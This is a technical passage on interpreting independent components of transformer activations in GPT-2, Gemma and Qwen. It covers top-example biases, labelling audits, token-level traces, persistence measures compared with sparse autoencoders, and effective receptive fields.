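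Some tokens have large scores on many components at once. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* defines a component's energy share at a token as its squared score divided by the sum of all the squared scores there. With 768 components of variance 1, that sum averages 768, but it can be far higher on unusual tokens. A token with a score of 12 and a sum of 5,000 has an energy share of about 3%, while a token with a score of 8 and a sum of 400 has a share of 16%. The first token ranks higher in the list of top examples, although the second is probably more informative about the component.

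Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a few unusual texts can dominate lists of top-scoring examples. They took 164,246 questions from Quora and found the ten with the highest values on each of 768 neurons. The 1% of questions that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in these top-ten lists. One question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 different neurons. It therefore makes sense to sort examples by score but also note each one's rank or energy share, and to give little weight to tokens that also head the lists of many other components.

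### What top examples leave out

A more serious problem is the illusion in that paper's title, which is that a neuron can seem to have a single meaning when all its top examples come from one collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by the 768 numbers in BERT's last layer at a special token, and treated each number as a neuron. On the Quora questions, the top examples of neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of a particular song. On passages from Wikipedia, they were about events on a stated date. On sentences from novels, they were about characters taking out or handing over some object. A label based on any one of these collections would have seemed convincing but failed on the other two. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections.

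Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the collections, which occupy such different regions of BERT's space that a simple linear classifier can tell them apart. They also point out that sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the sentences farthest along a direction may resemble one another because they are neighbours. If so, the top examples for almost any direction should have something in common. Consistent with this, annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random.

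These results don't transfer directly to ICA components, because they concern whole sentences, a different kind of model, and directions that weren't selected for being non-Gaussian. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions with a consistent meaning. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed the word's frequency rising or falling steadily as the neuron's value increased. Across all four collections, 1.9% did, which is still far above chance.

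Mixed text may reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and reports that each set of top examples in the study came from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that peaks only in one kind of text. Even in a varied corpus, the top examples for a component that scores highest on court opinions may all be court opinions, whatever else it responds to. Since the Pile records which collection each document came from, the analyst can make a separate list of top examples for each collection.

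Top examples can also hide a second meaning within the same text. Suppose a component has scores of 15 to 22 on 1,000 tokens of one kind and scores of 6 to 10 on 5,000 tokens of another. The top 50 examples will all be of the first kind, although the second is five times as common. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises existing automatic methods for assuming that each neuron encodes a single concept, and proposes a framework that allows several descriptions per neuron. One side of an ICA component may also need several descriptions.

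### Adding weaker examples

The obvious remedy is to sample from the whole range of scores. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 500 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. They showed a language model 40 passages for each feature and asked it for a label. A second language model used the label to guess which passages activate the feature (detection) or whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activate it (fuzzing). A third test measured whether the label was closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't (embedding). The table gives median scores, where 0.5 is chance.

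| Passages used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling across quantiles slightly improved the first two scores and slightly worsened the third. These differences are small compared with the variation between features, since the scores of the middle half of features spanned about 0.2. The active test passages also came equally from all ten deciles of activation. That is reasonable if the label is meant to describe the whole range, but Paulo and colleagues note that the advantage would not have appeared if they had tested only on the strongest activations.

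Labelling a feature from only its top examples, or from examples across its whole range of activations, can produce a poor label. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, which led to a broader label and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples clearly involved food and leftovers, but the wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54. An analyst who looks at both kinds of examples is less likely to make either mistake.

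*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) writes labels from just the ten highest-activating sentences. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) also uses the ten highest examples, arguing that weaker activations add noise, although it accepts that extreme examples may be untypical. Paulo and colleagues found that increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and that using 60 brought no further gain.

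Quantiles need adapting for ICA. The quantiles of an SAE feature's nonzero values cover only the tokens where it is active, but an ICA component has a nonzero score on practically every token. Even if the scores were Gaussian, the top tenth would begin at 1.3, so the other nine deciles would contain only tokens on which the component is barely active. Dividing the range of scores into bands of equal width works better. For a component that reaches 22, these might be 2 to 7, 7 to 12, 12 to 17 and 17 to 22, with five examples from each.

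Equal bands can also mislead because they may contain very different numbers of tokens. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about Anthropic's work on SAEs, calls for showing the share of activations in each band beside the examples. If the top band holds 40 tokens and the bottom one 9,000, a label that fits only the top band describes less than half a percent of the active tokens.

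Near-zero examples can show where the label is too broad. Random ones are of little use, because most text has nothing to do with any given label. Paulo and colleagues point out that a random inactive passage is unlikely to contain the token in question, so it cannot show whether a feature responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. The analyst should look for near-zero tokens that fit the proposed label. For the component that peaks at "bank", the analyst would search the corpus for other occurrences of "bank" and check which have low scores.

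Examples with the opposite sign show whether that side of the component has its own pattern. They can also make a label more precise, for instance if one side responds to questions and the other to answers.

Liu and Han look at middle-range, near-zero and opposite-sign examples only when the pattern in the top examples is ambiguous. The results for BERT suggest that this is not enough and that the weaker examples are most needed when the top ones look clear, because the top examples of neuron 221 were unambiguous within each collection.

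### Writing the label

The analyst then writes the shortest description that covers the examples on that side and excludes the near-zero ones. A label that names a property of the text is clearer than a list of words. For example, "Water, Removed", one of Liu and Han's labels for GPT-2, leaves open whether the component responds to two separate words or to something they have in common. The analyst should also record the fit, layer, component number, side, corpus, and range of scores that the examples covered. Liu and Han then revise this working label by trying the component on sentences they write themselves.

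Annotators use four levels of confidence. "High" means the label consistently explains what the annotator saw. "Medium" is for a clear pattern that is hard to summarise, such as "in", "the" or "to" after "tell" or "say". "Low" means the label explains only part of the behaviour, and "unclear" means the annotator found no reliable label.

They also assign each label to one of eight types. The examples in the table all come from components they labelled with high confidence.

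| Type | What the component responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Spelling or another surface feature | The letter Z (GPT-2) |
| Word | The identity of the token | "Kick" (Gemma) |
| Phrase | A short local construction | "Last" as in "last year" (Qwen) |
| Sentence | The structure or topic of a sentence | Contrast or opposition (Qwen) |
| Long-range | Distant earlier words, or repetition | A repeated item whose number increases (Gemma) |
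| Global | The genre or setting of the text | Reproductive health (Qwen) |
| Position | The token's place in the text | The start of an article after its title (Qwen) |
| Sophisticated | A more conditional pattern | Reference back to one of two recently introduced alternatives (Gemma) |

The types are useful for a quick survey, but they combine how much text matters with the kind of property involved. "Turkish language" counts as global, for example, although a single Turkish word is often enough to identify the language. The boundaries between types are also loose. Liu and Han classed two citation components in GPT-2 as sentence components and similar ones in Gemma and Qwen as phrase components. *ContextBench* (2025) instead rates 205 SAE features on three separate scales, for how often they are active, how diverse the activating text is, and how local the pattern is.

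### The audit of 150 components

Liu and Han's random sample of 150 converged components, which includes components of the token embeddings, gives an idea of how often this procedure succeeds. The table shows the results for the dominant side of each component.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence** | | | | |
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 | 127 |
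| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Type** | | | | |
| Word | 23 | 15 | 16 | 54 |
| Phrase | 8 | 11 | 14 | 33 |
| Sentence | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Global | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Form | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Long-range | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The types add up to 143, not 142, because one of the unclear components still received a type. The high-confidence share is 85%, and sampling error with 150 components gives a range of about 78% to 90%. The differences between the models are too small to mean much.

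About two thirds of the components with a type are word, phrase or form components, so the overall figure mostly reflects patterns that are visible at the token or right beside it. Annotators had high confidence in 53 of the 54 word components, 16 of the 20 sentence components and only 4 of the 7 long-range ones. Seven components are too few for a reliable rate, but the drop is consistent with patterns being harder to describe when their cause lies further back.

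The restriction to converged components probably makes little difference. At most 5% of components in an accepted layer had failed to converge, and even if annotators could label none of those, the high-confidence share would fall only to about 80%. Liu and Han also halved the number of components in difficult layers, and the directions they lost by doing so are a larger gap because the audit could not sample them.

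The choice of side matters more, because the 150 components have 300 sides and the audit covers only the more promising half. Musil and Mareček found that in word embeddings, usually only one side of a component was meaningful. If this is also true of transformers, the share of all sides that an annotator could label with confidence may be closer to half than to 85%.

The annotators also graded their own labels. A second expert later tested the 127 high-confidence labels on new sentences and rejected none, but that expert had seen the original labels. Having two people label the same components independently would be more informative. The six annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, averaging between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. For larger groups of raters, *Beyond Top Activations* uses a Bayesian model to combine the ratings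 and reduce this noise.

Liu and Han's most important omission is that they did not put random directions through the same procedure as a control. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 85% how much ICA contributes, since annotators found patterns for 82% of random directions in BERT.

Random directions would probably do worse under Liu and Han's procedure than they did in BERT, because finding something in common among ten sentences is much easier than writing a label that holds up on new ones. Paulo and colleagues have some evidence that the stricter standard makes a difference. Their labels for the features of an SAE with random weights had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for random labels and 0.76 for the labels of trained SAEs. The equivalent test for ICA would mix 50 random directions with 50 components, hide from the annotators which were which, and compare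 how often the annotators reached a high-confidence label for each group.

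## Telling a component that fires on one token from one that spans a passage

A list of top examples shows a component only where it scores highest, so the label tends to include the word at that point. The component's scores at the surrounding tokens show whether it responds to that word or to a longer stretch of text. A component's trace is its series of scores over the tokens of a passage.

To draw a trace, the analyst runs the model once on the whole passage, takes the activation at every position in the chosen layer, converts each activation to a score with the formula from the fit, and plots the scores in order. Each score depends only on the activation at its own position, so if the score stays high for ten tokens after the word that triggered it, the direction must still be present in the activations at all ten.

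### Two components on two sentences

Liu and Han drew traces for two components in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, C67 and C273, using two sentences. One was "She arrived at the library to study for her exam." The other was the sentence about Maya, who stops at the bank before a trip and waits in line to deposit a check and withdraw cash.

C67 stays close to zero throughout the library sentence. In the bank sentence, it becomes active around "bank" and is also active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The label "financial context" fits this trace better than "the word 'bank'", because a component for that word would have a single spike. An analyst who had seen only the peak at "bank" might have chosen the narrower label.

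This description could still fit either a component that responds to each financial word or one that stays active throughout a financial passage. The tokens between the financial words, such as "trip", "waiting" and "line", can distinguish the two. If the score falls to its usual level there and rises again at "deposit", the label should be "financial words". Liu and Han prefer the broader interpretation. However, in their analysis of another passage, they classify a layer-6 component labelled "Financial" as a word component. If this is C67, as its layer and label suggest, that classification supports the narrower label.

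C273 rises around "arrived at the library to study" and peaks near "to study". In the bank sentence, it also responds to stopping at a place and to waiting in line to do something, neither of which involves studying. Liu and Han therefore describe it as related to arrival or purpose. Someone who looked only at the peak might instead label it "'to' before a verb" or "education".

The model processes "arrived" before "to study", so a raised score at "arrived" cannot depend on a stated purpose. A label that requires both an arrival and a purpose would therefore be wrong about the start of the span.

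These traces plot absolute scores, which can hide a change of sign. A component with a score of +6 on "bank" and −6 on "cash" would look equally active on both words. Plotting signed scores is safer.

### The same word in four places

Another method is to compare the components active at each occurrence of the same word. Liu and Han did this with the paragraph from the previous section that uses "bank" four times. Maya goes to the bank to deposit a check, and later sits on the grassy bank of a river. She then reflects on the word's two meanings, first as a bank with counters, accounts and vaults, and then as a bank of earth. The table lists the five strongest components in GPT-2 at each "bank", in descending order.

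| | Maya's bank | Grassy bank | Bank with counters | Bank of earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Bank, mortgage; room or place; unlabelled; group, team; letter B | The same | The same | The same |
| Layer 6 | Financial; early in document; organization; place; dollar, euro | Building, place; place; financial; letter B; group, team | Follows "a"; financial; building, place; group, team; organization | Repetition; follows "a"; financial; building, place; unlabelled |
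| Layer 10 | Department; investment; $; early in document; spacious room | Crouch, sit; body movement; on something; area, field; spacious room | Department; investment; area, field; household item; adjective | Product, organization; together, couple; area, field; department; investment |

The embedding row is identical because the model looks up the same fixed vector for "bank" every time. The differences begin in the first layer, where "Town, village" and "Water" are among the strongest components at the grassy bank. The paragraph has mentioned a village and a river by that point in the text. In layer 10, none of the five strongest components at the grassy bank is about finance or means "riverbank". Liu and Han interpret the mixture as a scene made up of water, location, posture and movement.

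The table also adds to the trace of C67. The "Financial" component in layer 6 ranks first at Maya's bank and third at the grassy bank, so it seems to respond partly to the word itself. The two-sentence comparison could not show this because the library sentence does not contain "bank". The evidence is indirect, since the table gives only ranks and the paragraph mentions checks and cash just two sentences before the grassy bank. A riverbank sentence with no mention of finance before it would be a cleaner test.

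At the last "bank", financial components are among the five strongest in layers 4, 6, 8 and 10. At that point, the model has processed the passage only as far as "then a bank".

That may not be the whole explanation. The paragraph has placed Maya on a riverbank, remarked that one word keeps following her, and introduced the financial bank as the first of two, so a person who stopped reading at "then a bank" could guess that the second one belongs to the river. The financial components suggest that GPT-2 relies more on the nearby counters and vaults than on this contrast. The evidence from Qwen 3.5 2B Base is mixed. In layer 12, a component labelled "Homonym" is among the five strongest at the last "bank" and at none of the others, but in layer 18 the strongest component at that "bank" is about checking accounts.

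Such tables can mislead because "Financial" in layer 6 and "Financial" in layer 8 are separate components, and a lower rank need not mean a lower score. The first "bank" is also only the fifth word of the paragraph, so components for an early position in the document are among the five strongest at that word in every layer shown. Putting neutral text before a test sentence helps keep these components from displacing the ones of interest.

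### Numbers to replace the eye

Inspecting traces by eye is practical for a few components but not for the hundreds or thousands in a fit. The simplest summary of a trace is the share of tokens whose score is above a threshold. This measures how often the component is active, but not how the active tokens are arranged. Five high scores in a 20-token passage give a share of 25% whether they form one phrase or fall on five unrelated words.

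Run length, the number of consecutive tokens above the threshold, distinguishes these cases. If a share $p$ of tokens were above the threshold independently of one another, the average run would be $1/(1-p)$ tokens long, or about 1.01 for a share of 1%. An average of 5 would be far longer than chance would produce. However, a brief dip at a comma splits one span into two, so it makes sense to allow gaps of one or two tokens. A rare name that the tokenizer splits into four pieces can also produce a run of four even if the component responds only to that name, so it is worth counting words as well as tokens.

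Autocorrelation needs no threshold. FastICA gives each component's scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the autocorrelation at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is simply the average product of scores that far apart:

$$r(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[s^{(t)}s^{(t+\tau)}\big].$$

Strong scores dominate this average: a pair of tokens that both score 20 contributes as much as 100 pairs that both score 2. The average also combines the component's positive and negative sides, so a component with long spans on its positive side and isolated spikes on its negative side would get an uninformative value in between.

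Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure that concentrates on the tokens where a direction is active. For an SAE feature $j$, let $f_j^{(t)}$ be its activation at token $t$, and let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the projection of the model's activation onto the direction that the feature writes. The persistence at lag $\tau$ is

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}.$$

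(This $R$ is unrelated to the reading map of the fit.) The denominator is how far the projection is above its average when the feature is active, and the numerator is how far above average it still is $\tau$ tokens later. Suppose the projection averages 2 over all tokens, 12 where the feature is active, and 6 four tokens after that. Then $R(4)=(6-2)/(12-2)=0.4$, so 40% of the rise remains after four tokens.

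Luo and colleagues computed this ratio at lags from 1 to 512 tokens for SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They included only features that were active at least 256 times and had at least 64 usable starting points at every lag. They also excluded features whose denominator was close to zero, because that makes the ratio unstable.

The control text joins intact sentences from different documents, so that neighbouring sentences never come from the same one. Persistence fell roughly as a power of the lag, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in the shuffled text. If the power law held exactly, 26% of the persistence at lag 1 would remain at lag 64 in natural documents, compared with about 2% in the shuffled text. Much of the persistence over dozens of tokens therefore depends on the document as a whole.

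### Persistence for signed scores

Luo and colleagues defined $R(\tau)$ for SAE features, but it carries over to ICA with small changes. A component's score is almost never exactly zero, so the condition $f>0$ has to become a threshold $\theta$ on one side. On the text used for the fit, the average score is zero and drops out:

$$R_j^{+}(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[s_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid s_j^{(t)}>\theta\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[s_j^{(t)}\mid s_j^{(t)}>\theta\big]}.$$

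For the negative side, one first reverses all the signs. On other text, one subtracts the average as in the original formula. The result can depend on the threshold $\theta$, so it helps to compute it for two or three values. If the average later score is proportional to the current one, $R^{+}(\tau)$ equals the autocorrelation at every threshold. A large difference between $R^{+}(\tau)$ and the autocorrelation suggests that strong and weak activity last for different lengths of time, or that the positive and negative sides behave differently.

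The measure is cleaner for ICA in one respect, because it uses a reading direction, while the SAE version uses a writing direction. After an SAE feature for "bank" stops firing, a related feature for "deposit" could keep the projection high if their writing directions overlap.

The next table gives the values for four idealised components that score 8 in the places described and about 0 everywhere else.

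| Where the score is high | Longest run | R(1) | R(64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated words | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrases of five tokens | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One token in ten, at random, throughout articles on one topic | About 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Every token of those articles | The whole article | 1 | 1 |

The value is 0.8 because four of the five tokens in each phrase are immediately followed by another active token. Run length alone would misclassify the component in the third row. Its runs are almost as short as those of an isolated word, but its label should name a topic. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that conceptual SAE features commonly behave like this, firing at scattered positions across a context.

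Values from real documents are harder to interpret, because documents repeat words. A component that responds only to "bank" would have an $R(64)$ above zero, since an article that mentions a bank once will probably do so again. The shuffled control doesn't solve this, because shuffling removes both the repetition and the topic. One solution is to recompute the measure without the later tokens that repeat the starting word. If most of the persistence disappears, the component probably responds to the word itself.

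A component's score can stay high across a passage for different reasons. The model may be carrying information forward from the first financial word, or each new financial word may activate the component again. To tell which, we have to remove earlier text and check whether the score stays high. The effective receptive field, described in the next section, is based on this idea.

### Are ICA traces really smoother than SAE traces?

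Liu and Han compared ICA components with the features of a public SAE in GPT-2 Small, using the sentence about Maya's trip to the bank. At each token, they picked the strongest component and the strongest SAE feature, then plotted all the selected directions across the whole sentence. The SAE features mostly peaked at one token or a few neighbouring ones. Several ICA components varied more smoothly, including across the words related to banking. Liu and Han conclude that ICA components behave more like "compact contextual factors" than detectors of isolated events.

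A single sentence is weak evidence of a general difference between two methods. Similar plots for Gemma and Qwen show the two strongest directions per token, but they use the same sentence. The directions in the plots were also chosen for their peaks. A component that ranked third at every token would be the most persistent one in the sentence, yet it would never appear in the GPT-2 plot. An SAE feature could be left out in the same way, so the plots can't be used to judge the slowest directions in either method.

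Liu and Han divided each row by its own maximum, which makes the shapes easy to compare but removes differences in size between rows. Suppose an ICA component peaks at 6 and otherwise varies between −2 and 2. Its scores have a standard deviation of 1, so most of that variation is ordinary background. In a plot of rescaled absolute scores, it would reach up to a third of the peak's height and could look like gradual activity.

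The biggest problem is that an SAE sets weak activity to zero, while a linear score keeps it. In the SAEs of Luo and colleagues, the encoder first computes a raw value $\tilde f$ for each feature and then keeps it only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$f=\begin{cases}\tilde f & \text{if }\tilde f>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 3, raw values of 1.5, 2, 9, 2.5 and 1.5 become 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, so the plot shows a single spike even though the raw values rise and fall over five tokens. The persistence results suggest that this matters in practice, because the projection onto an SAE feature's direction stays raised after the feature has been active. So part of the difference between the ICA and SAE traces may come from how each method reads out a direction.

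Part of the difference in persistence may be real. The GPT-2 SAE has more than 29,000 features per layer, compared with at most 768 ICA components, so it has room for separate features for "deposit", "check" and "cash" where ICA might have one for all three. A fair test would plot both methods first without a threshold and then with thresholds that leave the same share of tokens active. It would compare run lengths and $R(\tau)$ for randomly chosen directions over many documents. If the ICA components were still more persistent in both versions, the difference would come from the directions themselves.

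### Training features to persist

Neither FastICA nor a standard SAE uses the order of the tokens. Several recent methods train SAEs differently so that some features follow longer stretches of text.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of the features for high-level information. These features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% fill in what is missing. An additional training term rewards similarity between the high-level features at a token and those at the token before it, and penalises similarity to those at tokens from other sequences. Without the penalty, the high-level features could be similar at neighbouring tokens by being constant everywhere.

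To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues take each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, divide it by the change in the model's activation at that step, and average over the active features. Lower values are smoother. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE, which is divided into two groups in the same way but has no reward for similarity between neighbouring tokens. Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance. In Pythia-160M, the scores were 0.09 and 0.12.

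Luo and colleagues later trained their own Temporal SAEs and only partly reproduced this result. In Gemma, the high-level group was again smoother, scoring 0.10 against 0.15 for the rest (lower is smoother), but in Pythia it was less smooth, at 0.18 against 0.11. Their persistence measure did not clearly separate the two groups in either model. Assigning features to a group in advance therefore does not guarantee that they will persist.

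Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The strongest features switched on and off near the boundaries between parts, and their labels matched the content. But some features kept firing in later, unrelated parts. These SAEs read one activation at a time, so the cause must lie in the activations, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the earlier context. The same could happen with an ICA component, so a finance label is not necessarily wrong if its component is still active at the start of a poem that follows a bank report.

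The Persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues have no groups fixed in advance. Each feature has a state $h$ that mixes its previous value with the new activation $a$, in a proportion $\lambda$ that the feature learns during training:

$$h^{(t)}=\lambda h^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda)\,a^{(t)}.$$

With $\lambda$ near 0, the state follows the current token. With $\lambda=0.9$, a single activation of 10 gives a state of 1, followed by 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The SAE reconstructs the model's activation from these states, so training tends to produce a high $\lambda$ only where carrying information forward improves the reconstruction. Most features were fast. The slow ones, which Luo and colleagues define as the 1% with the highest $\lambda$, carried a lot of information about topics. On text that switched between academic subjects, the slowest features predicted the current subject almost as well as features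 chosen using the subject labels.

The slow features are smooth largely because the formula multiplies every change in the activation by $1-\lambda$. Luo and colleagues checked this by measuring the activations before they enter the state. In Gemma, the slow features' states scored 0.03 for smoothness, but their activations scored 0.26, which is rougher than the 0.14 or 0.15 of standard SAEs.

The learned memory is also shorter than the name suggests. Without new activations, a state halves every $\ln 0.5/\ln\lambda$ tokens. The slow features that Luo and colleagues give as examples have a $\lambda$ between 0.37 and 0.70 in Pythia, so their states halve within about two tokens, and between 0.77 and 0.92 in Gemma, where they halve within about eight. Such a feature can follow a topic for a whole page only if new tokens keep reactivating it. Other features may have longer memories, since $\lambda$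 can be as high as 0.999, which gives a half-life of nearly 700 tokens.

Fast features were relatively more active on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. The top tokens for a topic feature could therefore be mostly commas, with the topic visible only in the surrounding text. Automatic labels also predicted the activations of slow features less well than those of fast ones, with scores of 0.79 against 0.89 in Gemma. The scoring used the activations at individual tokens, so it may underestimate labels that describe a whole passage.

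### Averaging over a span

Another approach is to average the activations over a stretch of text before training the SAE. Der and colleagues do this for each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the model). They compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes and keeps slow ones. Details of individual words largely cancel out, while anything present throughout the turn remains.

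In one example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles. The ordinary SAE had active features for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the error. Der and colleagues then asked a language model which of two lists of feature labels described a turn more completely. The lists from the turn-averaged SAE won 87.9% of their comparisons on average.

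Averaging also removes detail that distinguishes one text from another. When the judge used feature labels to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with the ordinary SAE features that peaked highest in the turn. The better choice depends on whether the analyst wants to characterise a text or tell it apart from others.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Its Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average of the chunk it receives. Its Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately. The wording of one chunk helps little in predicting the next, so this objective favours features for the subject the two chunks share.

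In random samples of 1,000 features, a language model judged 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features to represent a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. Wang and colleagues also used the features to pick out, from a pool of 749 targets and distractors, another chunk of the same document that shared little vocabulary with the first. The right chunk was among the top five 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk features and 64.1% with those of a Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk features were also the most likely to be active in both of two neighbouring chunks, after subtracting the rate for chunks from different documents.

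The order of operations explains some of these gains. For the token-level SAEs, Wang and colleagues apply the threshold at each token and then average, so a weak signal present on every token can be removed before the averaging. For the chunk-level SAEs, they average first, which cancels out much of the word-specific detail and gives a weak but steady signal a better chance of being among the strongest.

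ICA avoids this problem because its scores are linear. The average of a component's scores over a passage is exactly the score of the average normalised activation, so an existing fit works on spans of any length without retraining. In a 100-token passage, one spike of 20 adds only 0.2 to the average, while a steady score of 2 gives an average of 2. Ranking passages by average score, alongside the usual list of top tokens, therefore takes little compute and helps find components that are never prominent at any one token. The average does not show where in the passage the component was active, so the analyst still needs the trace.

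### Relatives of ICA that use order

Signal processing offers methods that find directions from their behaviour over time. *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (2014) describes two of them, AMUSE and second-order blind identification (SOBI). Both begin by whitening the data, as ICA does. AMUSE then measures how the whitened activations $z$ relate to those $\tau$ steps later:

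$$C_\tau=\mathbb{E}\big[z^{(t)}z^{(t+\tau)\top}\big].$$

If the sources are uncorrelated with one another at every lag, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions of the sources, and each eigenvalue is a source's autocorrelation at that lag. *Blind Source Separation* (2016) explains that this works only if no two sources have the same autocorrelation. If two do, the data do not determine their directions within the plane they span.

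Relying on a single lag is fragile because methods based on just two matrices are very sensitive to errors in estimating them (*On the blind source separation of human electroencephalogram by approximate joint diagonalization*, 2008). SOBI therefore uses several lags and looks for the rotation that comes closest to making all the matrices diagonal at once. SOBI can also separate Gaussian signals, which ICA cannot, according to *Blind source separation in 3rd generation gravitational-wave detectors* (2024).

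Using the order of the tokens would help find properties that ICA tends to miss because they are true of about a fifth of all text. A direction for the past tense, for example, would stay on for long stretches, so SOBI could find it by its autocorrelation. Liu and Han suggest several other variants of ICA for future work, but none that uses the order of the tokens.

The main obstacle is the number of components. If 768 directions had autocorrelations spread between 0 and 1, neighbouring values would be about 0.0013 apart on average. The sampling error of a correlation is about 0.001 even with a million independent tokens, and tokens from the same document are far from independent. Many pairs would therefore be indistinguishable at any one lag, and SOBI could separate them only if they differed at other lags. SOBI also assumes that the signals' statistical properties stay constant over time,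 which is doubtful for a corpus that switches from court opinions to code. An analyst would at least have to compute the lagged products within documents only, and would need activations from consecutive tokens, which Liu and Han's original sample of random positions does not provide.

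## Measuring how much preceding text a component needs

A trace shows where a component is active, but not which earlier words it depends on. To find out, an analyst can delete the text before a target token, run the model again and see whether the component still responds. Liu and Han summarise the result as the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens, ending at the target token, that suffices to restore the component's response there. An ERF of 1 means that the target token is enough by itself.

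### How the calculation works

For each component, Liu and Han find the token with the largest absolute score. They then collect the examples whose scores have the same sign and more than half that absolute value. If that token's score is −22, the set contains only examples that score below −11.

This typically gives them about 20 examples per component, which is surprisingly few. Roughly one in a thousand words in ordinary English is "after", so a component that responds to it should have hundreds of examples above half its maximum in a million tokens. They presumably chose from a short list of top examples that they had already stored. If so, the ERF describes only a component's strongest responses, as any list of top examples does.

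For each example, they run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to eleven. After each run, they compute the scores at the target and rank all components by absolute score. The component counts as recovered if it is among the top 15 and has its original sign. The search stops at the first length that works:

$$\mathrm{erf}_j(x,t)=\min\{k\in\{1,\dots,11\}:\ R_j(x,t,k)=1\},$$

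where $R_j(x,t,k)$ is 1 if the last $k$ tokens recover component $j$ at token $t$ of text $x$, and 0 otherwise. An example that fails at all eleven lengths gets the value 11 and a mark as unrecovered. The component's ERF is the mean over its examples.

Suppose a component scores +14 on the last word of "She went to the bank to deposit a check". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Text the model receives | Score on "check" | Rank | Recovered? |
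|---|---|---|---|
| check | +0.8 | 210 | No |
| a check | −3.1 | 12 | No, because the sign is wrong |
| deposit a check | +5.2 | 9 | Yes |

The value for this example is 3. If three other examples need 1, 4 and 5 tokens and a fifth is unrecovered, and so counted as 11, the component's ERF is (3 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 11)/5 = 4.8. The fifth example might really need 200 tokens, which would make the true average 42.6.

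### Context needed and length of activity

A component's ERF is easy to confuse with its span, the run of neighbouring tokens over which it stays active. A component can need a lot of text to become active and then respond at a single token, or need almost none and respond throughout a document. The table gives one component of each kind, with its ERF. The spans are inferred from the labels, not measured from traces.

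| | Needs little preceding text | Needs much preceding text |
|---|---|---|
| **Active on one token** | The word "after" (GPT-2, layer 0, C192): 1.0 | A section header that repeats an earlier one (GPT-2, layer 8, C738): 7.7 |
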